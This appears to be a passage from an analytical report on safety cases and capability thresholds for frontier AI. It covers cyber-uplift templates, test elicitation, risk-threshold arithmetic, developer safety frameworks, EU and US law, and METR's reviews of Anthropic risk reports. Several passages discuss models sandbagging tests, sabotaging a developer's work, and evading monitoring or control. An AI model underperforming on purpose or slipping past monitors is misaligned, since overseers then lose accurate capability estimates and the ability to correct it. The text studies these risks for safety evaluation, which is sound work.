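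Goemans and colleagues state the top claim in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical limit for frontier AI. They also assume someone else has weighed the system's benefits and decided how much risk is acceptable. The risk acceptance criterion therefore comes from outside the safety case, as it does in AMLAS, but here there is no safety case for a larger system to supply it.

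They next divide attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. This covers every possible attack, but it puts everything that nobody has foreseen into the second group. The claim for that group is that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. The evidence is that the developer monitors for them, will revise the safety case if one appears, and has a procedure for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues object that this evidence is attached directly to the claim, with no argument connecting them. The missing argument matters because monitoring can show that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond, but not that there is no risk of one. If the developer has published the weights, it also cannot take the model offline.

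Each risk model for conventional attacks combines an attacker, a method and a target. There are seven levels of attacker, from a novice without technical skills to a well-resourced state. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" (perhaps a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend) looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The next level up is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. The system provides uplift if it lets the non-expert perform at least as well as the apprentice.

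The developer must test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system which cannot enable simple attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones. This reasoning is less reliable for a language model than for human students, who mostly learn simple things first. A model might fail to guide a beginner through a whole attack and still save an expert team weeks of work on one difficult part of it. The definition of uplift also ignores volume. If a model let ten times as many non-experts attempt attacks without making any of them more skilled, the definition would count no uplift, because nobody would have moved up a level. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a definition that includes the scale and frequency of attacks.

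The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. They are easy to score automatically because a player either finds the string or does not. To set the limits, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises without the AI system's help. Experiments are the best source of these baselines, but volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers. In one example, the AI system passes if it scores no higher than the apprentice baseline, so a system that exactly matched an apprentice would pass, even though a match already counts as uplift.

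Evaluations can be fully automated, automated with hints from a person, or run as experiments in which people attempt the tasks with the system's help. The human experiments match the risk model most closely, but they are expensive and hard to do well. Automated tests are still necessary, because an attacker with some technical skill could build the system into an agent that achieves more than the attacker could by chatting with it.

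### An upper limit on ability

AMLAS mostly sets minimum levels of performance, whereas the cyber template sets a maximum by requiring the system to score below an apprentice.

Because the developer has already assumed the worst user, the limit on hacking ability is the same in every product, unlike the permitted error rate for drug doses. This is the main reason threat models suit general-purpose models better than the classical derivation does. But the limit also denies that ability to honest users, such as security testers. Buhl and colleagues list the defensive uses of dangerous capabilities among the open questions for inability arguments.

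If testers fail to get the best performance out of a pedestrian detector, they underestimate its accuracy, and the developer spends money improving a detector that was good enough. The same mistake with a language model leads testers to underestimate its ability to do harm, so the developer may release a model that is more dangerous than its safety case claims. Commercial incentives make the mistake more likely with language models, because a detector's developer needs a high score, while a language model's developer wants high scores on almost every test except those that could delay release.

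### Testing a model at its best

One success proves that a model has an ability, but Clymer and colleagues explain that proving it lacks one is harder, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. Even if a model fails an exercise 20 times in a row, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its chance of success is below about 14 per cent per attempt. At 14 per cent, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

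Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. Testers rewrite the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and build it into an agent. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of people doing the task correctly. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues called this kind of fine-tuning the gold standard, because a model that still fails afterwards probably lacks the ability. But the results can be misleading if there are too few examples, or if the model would have solved the task in a way the examples don't show.

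A hypothetical example shows how much the significance of a failed test depends on elicitation. Suppose that, before any tests, experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without the ability always fails the test. With thorough elicitation, a model that has the ability fails only 5 per cent of the time, so a failed test lowers the experts' estimate to about 1 per cent. With careless elicitation, a model that has the ability fails half the time, so a failed test lowers the estimate only to 11 per cent. If a report gives the score but doesn't describe the elicitation, readers cannot tell which estimate applies.

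Goemans and colleagues match the effort spent on elicitation to the attacker in the risk model. Limited elicitation may be enough if the attackers are amateurs, but for the most capable attackers, testers should use the best known methods and continue until further work brings little improvement. Even then, a state might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model on, which the testers could not copy. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting stricter limits to allow for this.

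A model might also underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models, but that judgement does not carry over to later models. Their main safeguard is again fine-tuning, because a model could resist it only after a sudden jump in ability.

Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which developers can measure by testing easier versions of a dangerous task. If the model fails those, small improvements after release are unlikely to make it dangerous. But models pass easier tests early, perhaps while they are still harmless, and developers then have to rely on harder tests that leave less margin. Jackson and colleagues report that benchmark saturation, where models score too highly for a test to distinguish between them, is a growing problem for risk assessment.

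### Later templates

Developers cannot rely on inability arguments for long if their models keep improving. Buhl and colleagues expected this in 2024. Clymer and colleagues rated the argument weak for very capable systems, reasoning that AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) therefore replaces the claim that a model cannot help with a claim about how much it helps once safeguards are in place. The developer first estimates the risk without the model, based on how long an attack would take and how many novices would be willing to spend that time. It then estimates the risk with the safeguarded model available. The uplift is the difference between the two estimates. The argument again depends on the developer's service, because the safeguards are part of that service.

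Other researchers have tried to quantify whole threat models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the cyber models estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the resulting damage. They therefore account for the volume of attacks, which the earlier template neglected. Human experts and experts simulated by language models estimate how a model's benchmark scores affect these quantities. This can produce a range for expected annual damage, which a decision-maker can compare with a limit.

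These figures depend heavily on judgement. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume their quantities are independent, although this is rarely justified. The number of possible pairwise correlations grows quickly, from ten for five quantities to 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues also expect the baseline, meaning what people could do without AI, to disappear as more attackers use AI. Researchers would then find it harder to measure and may have to run experiments.

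Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined how confident anyone could be in the cyber template's conclusion. They took a fragment with only seven components, all of which had to be true. Assuming the components were independent, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each to be 95 per cent confident in the whole fragment, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. With 90 per cent confidence in each, overall confidence would fall to 48 per cent. They note that several separate arguments for the same claim might improve the result.

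Even 95 per cent confidence in a safety case would be low when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the safety case is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the model has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. This adds a risk of one in 20,000 per year, which is 500 times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Readers of a safety case therefore need to know both the claimed level of risk and the probability that the argument is wrong. Barrett and colleagues found such confidence figures hard to produce, but thought that trying to produce them improved the safety case. They recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters.

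Lee and colleagues have since proposed reusable patterns for several recurring problems, including abilities that developers discover only through testing, comparisons with an existing process when there is no agreed right answer, and models that change after release. The patterns make it easier to keep a safety case up to date. However, the case study is a government system built to evaluate tenders, so it does not test the patterns on a model sold without a defined use.

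### Missing scenarios

A threat model covers only the paths that somebody has thought of. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody can assess every possible scenario for a widely available general-purpose model. Clymer and colleagues argue that the list need not be complete if the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers at finding strategies. This standard is more realistic but hard to verify, because a company learns which strategies its red team missed only when an attacker uses them or another team finds them.

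The break-in at the Medicare portal shows a different kind of omission, because it had no human attacker and every risk model in the cyber template begins with one. Goemans and colleagues left systems that act autonomously to later research and described such abilities as speculative. Developers can add the model itself to the list of attackers, but they also need threat models for a system that causes damage while doing a legitimate task.

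A more systematic search might find some of the missing paths. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that frontier companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence use one such method, STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis). Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives, and ask whether each control action could be unsafe if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

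Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company. The analysis identified causes that an unstructured analysis might miss, including human and organisational causes and some that arise when every part works as designed. It also linked each cause to a hazard and a loss, so analysts can see what to revise when the system changes. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and recommends that companies run a pilot and compare its results with those of their current methods. The study shows that STPA can be used on such a system, but without that comparison it is unclear how much STPA adds. STPA may take only modest effort. Two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, applied it to the reliability of a service and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

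STPA also needs a system to map. Mylius could draw a boundary around the company because the agent and the people who supervised it were all inside. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the analyst's map would again be missing most of the controllers.

### Proxy tasks and the real step

A proxy task can also test the wrong thing. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player knows there is a flag to find, while a real attacker does not know whether a network has a weakness. A real attack also combines many steps, and Goemans and colleagues warn that adding up scores on separate tasks may understate what a system can do when it combines its abilities.

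The questions about biological weapons have a different weakness. If the hard part of making these weapons is the laboratory work, as Narayanan and Kapoor thought, a model could answer nearly all the questions and still give terrorists little practical help. A high score would then exaggerate the danger, but a low score would still be reassuring if giving useful help requires knowing the answers. That is enough for an inability argument, which needs only tasks that a dangerous model would be sure to pass.

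Developers can improve the tests. The experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues broadly agreed that developers should design benchmarks for particular scenarios, and they welcomed a move towards open-ended tests in realistic computer networks. Outside reviewers can also check that the developer did not select tasks to suit its model. These measures reduce the gap between a test task and the step it represents in a real attack, but only experience with real attacks can show how large that gap was.

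### Deriving the limit

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify a finished model by showing that it does nothing bad in tests. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test aircraft don't crash. For models, such decisions might include what to leave out of the training data.

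The criticism is right about timing, since a developer that waits until the end can do little except restrict or withhold the model. But the comparison with aircraft is limited because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, developers of current models have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. A developer can remove documents about weapons from the training data, but it has to run the same tests to find out how much ability remains.

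Feakins and colleagues also count setting derived safety requirements "among the most significant challenges" of safety cases for advanced AI. They argue briefly that other industries have regulations and standards from which such requirements follow, while frontier AI does not. The cyber template illustrates the difficulty. A full derivation would start from a tolerable amount of harm, then work out how many additional successful attacks that allows, how much help a model may give, and what score it may reach. Goemans and colleagues supply the last step by comparing the system's score with those of people at different skill levels, but they do not derive the limit that no attacker may move up a level. A model that halved the time a non-expert needed could still pass, even though it might cause more harm than one that turned a few non-experts into apprentices.

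A standards body could adopt the apprentice level by convention, which would make different companies' safety cases easier to compare. To justify that level, the body would still need an estimate of how much harm additional apprentices would do, which depends on how many people want to attack and how well their targets defend themselves.

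## Capability thresholds: how they are set and what they require

The cyber template in effect limits a model to the skill of an apprentice, but nobody has worked out how much harm that limit allows. Most frontier developers' safety frameworks have the same gap. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which further safety measures become obligatory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine of the twelve used capability thresholds.

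A capability threshold creates a duty for the developer: if the model can do X, the developer must have Y in place. AMLAS, by contrast, ends with a condition that the model must meet. Y usually has to be ready before release, but for the most dangerous abilities, which OpenAI labels "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development.

### Three steps from risk to capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how developers could derive these levels from a tolerable amount of harm:

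1. Fix a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Someone has to decide which harms count, over what period and in which places, and how much of them is acceptable.
2. Build risk models, or threat models, for those harms.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the measures that would bring it back down. Besides the risk models, developers can use records of near misses and small-scale harm, extrapolate trends, and vary their inputs to see how far the answer moves.

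The level of ability found in this way becomes the capability threshold, and the developer can then base its decisions mainly on tests of what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues prefer this to re-estimating the risk for every release, because there is little data from past incidents and experts' estimates of rare, extreme events are unreliable.

For the same reason, they want the risk threshold to inform the capability threshold but not determine it. A company might keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lenient, because the capability has large benefits or the estimates seem unreliable. This is reasonable advice if the company is honest, but a less honest company could use it to excuse a threshold it knows is too lenient.

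### Numerical limits in other industries

Some industries start with a numerical limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these figures, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

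Such figures are partly conventions. Most regulators appear to have reviewed and copied the limits of other industries or countries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The limit of one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues would fall towards the lenient end of this range.

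Aircraft engineers can design to a numerical safety limit. They know the aircraft's parts and have records of how often similar parts fail, so they can show whether a design meets the limit. Frontier AI developers could adopt the same one-in-a-billion limit, but they would have no comparable way to calculate whether a model met it.

A limit also means little unless it specifies which dangers it covers. The US once set three separate limits for rocket launches, each of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, but an operator could now offset a high risk from debris with a low risk from toxic gas.

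### Twenty attempts a year

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the three steps involve. Suppose that criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to attack a country's power companies. Without the model's help, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes 500 million dollars of damage. The expected loss is therefore 100 million dollars a year. Suppose also that a regulator will tolerate 50 million dollars of added loss a year because of the model. The calculation is then

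permitted rise in success rate = tolerated added loss ÷ (attempts × damage per success).

With these figures, the limit is 50 million ÷ (20 × 500 million), or 0.005. The model may raise the success rate by at most half a percentage point, from 1 to 1.5 per cent. In a country with 40 attempts a year, the same model may raise it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The result is different if the model itself causes the extra attempts, perhaps by persuading more criminals that they could succeed. If the success rate stays the same, going from 20 to 40 attempts adds 100 million dollars a year in losses. That is twice the tolerated loss, even though the model has not made any attacker more skilful.

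Nobody knows the inputs precisely. If the true number of attempts is between 10 and 40, and the damage per success is between 250 million and a billion dollars, the allowance could be anywhere from an eighth of a percentage point to two percentage points. Neither companies nor governments could do this calculation well alone because, as Koessler and colleagues note, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about attackers and about weak points in society.

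The tolerated loss also has to specify how many models it covers. If ten developers are each allowed a loss of 50 million dollars, the country has accepted a loss of 500 million. Koessler and colleagues recommend that limits for existing dangers such as cyberattacks refer to marginal risk, the increase that a model causes, but they say the baseline is hard to choose. If a competitor's model has already raised the success rate to 1.5 per cent, a second model with the same abilities may add almost nothing. Every developer could then justify releasing a dangerous model because another developer had already released one or soon would.

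### From half a percentage point to a test score

The developer still needs a test for its model, and the most direct would be an experiment in which some volunteers attempt realistic attacks with the model and others without it. Researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance.

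Dividing the attack into stages can make the experiment smaller. Suppose that one attacker in ten finds a weakness, and one in ten of those manages to exploit it, which gives the original 1 per cent. If the model raises the first figure to 15 per cent and does not change the second, the overall rate reaches 1.5 per cent. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent takes about 680 people in each group. This is still a large trial, and it assumes that the model does not help with the second stage and that volunteers behave like criminals.

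A company could not repeat such a trial for every new model, so it would have to relate the results to an automated test. Suppose trials with several older models show no benefit to attackers from models that score below 40 out of 100 on a set of hacking exercises. Above 40, every ten points add a tenth of a percentage point to attackers' success rate. The increase then reaches the allowed half a percentage point at a score of 90, which becomes the capability threshold.

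| True effect of ten more points on the success rate | Score at which the allowance runs out |
|---|---|
| 0.05 percentage points | None (the scale ends too soon) |
| 0.1 percentage points | 90 |
| 0.25 percentage points | 60 |

The results of a handful of trials could easily be consistent with all three rows. If the last row is correct and the developer sets the threshold at 90, a model just below it adds about $125 million in damage a year, two and a half times the limit. Setting the threshold at 60 would avoid this, but the developer might then spend heavily on safeguards for a harmless model. The relationship can also change after the trials, as attackers get better at using models.

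Sometimes the available tests no longer give a useful score. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic report from February 2026, describes how models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Such a survey may be more informative than a test that every model passes, but it has no fixed scale on which an outsider could set a threshold.

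### One threshold in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that could help people with modest skills or resources make biological or chemical weapons. For Anthropic, the table uses version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. It also uses version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

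| Developer | Threshold | Published reasoning for the level | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | A description of the actor and the harm, without an estimate of likelihood | Filters on inputs and outputs, access controls, continual searches for ways around the filters, and security for the weights |
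| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | A threat model that an internal advisory group approves; the level marks a significant increase in an existing risk | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and security controls during development |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives actors with low to medium resources help that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | An analysis of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm; the level is the minimum set of abilities needed | Measures against misuse after release and against theft of the weights |

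None of the three thresholds contains a probability or a number of victims. They depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which competent evaluators could apply differently to the same trial. If novices complete 20 per cent of the laboratory steps without a model and 30 per cent with it, one evaluator might call the help meaningful and another might not. Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold, since expected harm combines likelihood with severity, but nobody could calculate whether a model had reached it without a figure for "severe scale".

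The fixed baselines are a strength. Because OpenAI compares each model with the tools of 2021, a series of small improvements can still add up to crossing the threshold. Anthropic names no baseline for this threshold. For the next one up, which concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, it compares the model with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

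Anthropic also gives a clearer reason for that higher level. It considers scarce expertise the main barrier to novel weapons, so it sets the threshold where a model could give a team with millions of dollars a substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists (it suggests hundreds). Biologists could dispute this claim, which makes it more useful than an adjective alone. The claim doesn't cover how many such teams exist or how likely they are to try to build these weapons.

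Threshold labels can't be compared directly across companies. Microsoft classes a model as "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor to use a known weapon. OpenAI uses "High" for help to novices with known threats, and reserves "Critical" for graver dangers. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the companies, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. A benchmark score is more precise than a word such as "meaningful" and easier for outsiders to check, but it is no better justified as a threshold unless the company has derived it from a tolerable risk.

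A clear threshold does not ensure that the measures it requires stay in place. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters when it published its August 2026 risk report.

### What European and American law adds

The European Union classifies a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a model with systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues regard such compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, because computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

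The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice adds requirements for developers of these models who choose to sign it. Under the provisions that METR reproduces, signatories must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must base the tiers on capabilities, and may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. Signatories must also justify why they consider the risk at a given tier acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

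Signatories must separately estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they do not have to use those estimates to define their tiers. Koessler and colleagues would instead start by deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Code partly restores this step by requiring signatories to justify why a risk is acceptable, but it lets them propose the acceptable level themselves. The requirement that tiers be measurable may be harder to meet. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot currently specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

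California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Developers set the thresholds themselves, but the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

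This definition sets a minimum severity for a single event but no likelihood or frequency. In the example of the power companies, each successful attack costs 500 million dollars, so none would count. If a model raised the success rate to 50 per cent, ten successful attacks a year would cost five billion dollars in total, but no single incident would reach a billion. The cyberattack clause would also exclude attacks that human criminals directed with the model's help, whatever the damage. Companies can use the definition to identify which harms their frameworks have to cover, but they could not use it as the risk threshold in the first of the three steps.

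New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's SB 53. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that AI companies' existing frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and the EU's AI Act.

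In its own policy, Anthropic applies "catastrophic" to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, rather than using California's definition. It deals with the legal definitions in separate compliance documents. An incident that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but might not be one under the policy.

### Possibility without likelihood

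Koessler and colleagues criticise developers for asking mostly whether an ability could lead to disaster and neglecting how likely that is. Google DeepMind's method of finding the minimum abilities needed for severe harm seems open to this objection. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a capability threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a checkpoint that leads to more testing, explaining that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require its stricter safeguards. The change may well have been right, but without an estimate of the risk before and after, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had corrected a mistake or relaxed its standard.

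Ignoring likelihood can also make a threshold too lenient. Criminals can already attack power companies, so a model that only triples the number of successful attacks doesn't make any new kind of attack possible, and it could fall below the threshold.

Thresholds in different fields can also permit very different amounts of harm. Suppose a company's cyber threshold allows models that add one expected death a year, while its biological threshold allows models that add 50. The company could probably save lives by moving some of its safety budget from cyberattacks to biology, but it cannot tell this from thresholds that only describe what models can do. It could see the difference from risk thresholds that used the same unit for both fields. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating the risks would be enough for this, even without setting a limit.

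Measuring different harms in a common unit involves moral choices that companies rarely state. SB 53 treats 50 casualties and a billion dollars as equivalent, which implicitly values each casualty at 20 million dollars. Companies also differ in which dangers they track. OpenAI and Google DeepMind include cyberattacks, but none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy is about them.

### Safety integrity levels

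Capability levels with matching safeguards resemble the safety integrity levels that engineers use for alarms, shut-off valves and railway signals. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four levels. If the pressure in a chemical vessel would become dangerous once in ten years, and people will tolerate a rupture once in 50,000 years, the automatic shut-off may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. This puts it at level 3, which covers failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The standard prescribes design and checking methods for each level, partly because engineers can seldom show such a low failure rate for software through testing alone.

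Early versions of Anthropic's policy had a loosely similar structure, with AI Safety Levels that each came with a list of controls. But engineers calculate an integrity level by dividing one rate by another, so it shows how much protection they need, whereas a capability threshold only indicates that some protection is needed. In the same kind of calculation for a model, if the model without safeguards would raise attackers' success rate by five percentage points and the allowance is half a point, the safeguards have to remove nine-tenths of the help. None of the thresholds in the three frameworks leads to a figure like this.

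An integrity level also belongs to one function in one plant, and the prescribed methods rest on decades of experience with similar functions. Anthropic has since abandoned fixed lists of controls for future models, calling them "overly rigid". It now describes what a developer should be able to argue, for example that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This approach is closer to a safety case than to an integrity level, and it suits a technology with little history. But it removes the main benefit of fixed levels, which was that everyone knew in advance what the next level would require.

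### Developers as judges of their own limits

Koessler and colleagues warn that a company may engage in motivated reasoning if it decides how much risk is acceptable after an assessment. Setting the limit in advance helps, but it increases the temptation to underestimate the risk. They suggest that companies use outside assessors and assign steps of the threat model to different people, so that nobody can manipulate the final estimate. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits.

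Anthropic's policy shows how much a developer can change its own limits. The first version required measures at each capability level that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and GovAI notes that the company committed to pause development if it could not implement them in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

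Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, listed this change among his criticisms of Anthropic in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and summarises it as a defence of the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger from the others. But an aircraft maker cannot sell an unsafe aircraft because its rivals' are worse, since the regulator holds every maker to the same limit. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to apply its recommendations would probably be through third parties with authority over every relevant developer.

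Some binding promises remain. Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead, has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It has also promised to match competitors if all of them have strong safety measures. Neither promise applies in a close race with careless rivals, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

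### Doubling the pace of research

Anthropic has defined the policy's threshold for automated research more exactly than its other thresholds. The concern is that AI could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely.

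Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, so the doubled rate is 81-fold. Few capability thresholds are this concrete, but this one was still hard to apply. In its August 2026 risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR then examined a private version of the report and other unpublished data. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In Anthropic's example, that would be about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, and the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement.

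METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

Anthropic had changed the definition on 8 July, a week before that date. The change clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress was constant or slowing overall, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic published its reasons with the change and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The reasons are plausible, since the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. Still, in most industries a manufacturer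 could not redefine a limit a week before being assessed against it.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to rely on expectations. Acting early makes sense when measurements show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. But as Zinner points out, outsiders have not seen enough of the forecasts to judge them.

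The threshold triggers modest requirements compared with the danger it describes. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and better internal testing of its safeguards. It must also obtain an outside review if it redacts important parts of a risk report on models that cross the threshold. It is unclear whether a finding based on future models triggers this duty. The promise to delay development also concerns models that cross the threshold, which the policy calls highly capable. This promise can apply as soon as Anthropic is about to develop such a model, provided the company has a clear lead.

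### Low risk because of limited ability

METR had already reviewed another part of the August report, on the danger that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. The policy's threshold for this danger covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Unusually, it depends on how an organisation uses a model as well as on what the model can do. For now, Anthropic expects the danger mainly inside large AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained, so this threshold has the most definite enclosing system of any in the policy.

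Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, worded with terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Other claims concern whether the models behave as their developers intend (alignment) and how likely monitoring and other measures are to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

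Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

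The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic is therefore some evidence that the risk was low in the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's argument was sound.

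Anthropic's policy allows the safety argument to be simple at first and to rest heavily on the limits of what models can do, but demands more as the risk becomes harder to rule out. It is difficult to recognise when those limits are no longer enough to support the argument, especially if a model deliberately underperforms in tests. After that point, the argument has to rely more on monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

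## Treating the developer's own service as the enclosing system

When tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability, and has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. According to the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they have responded with safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

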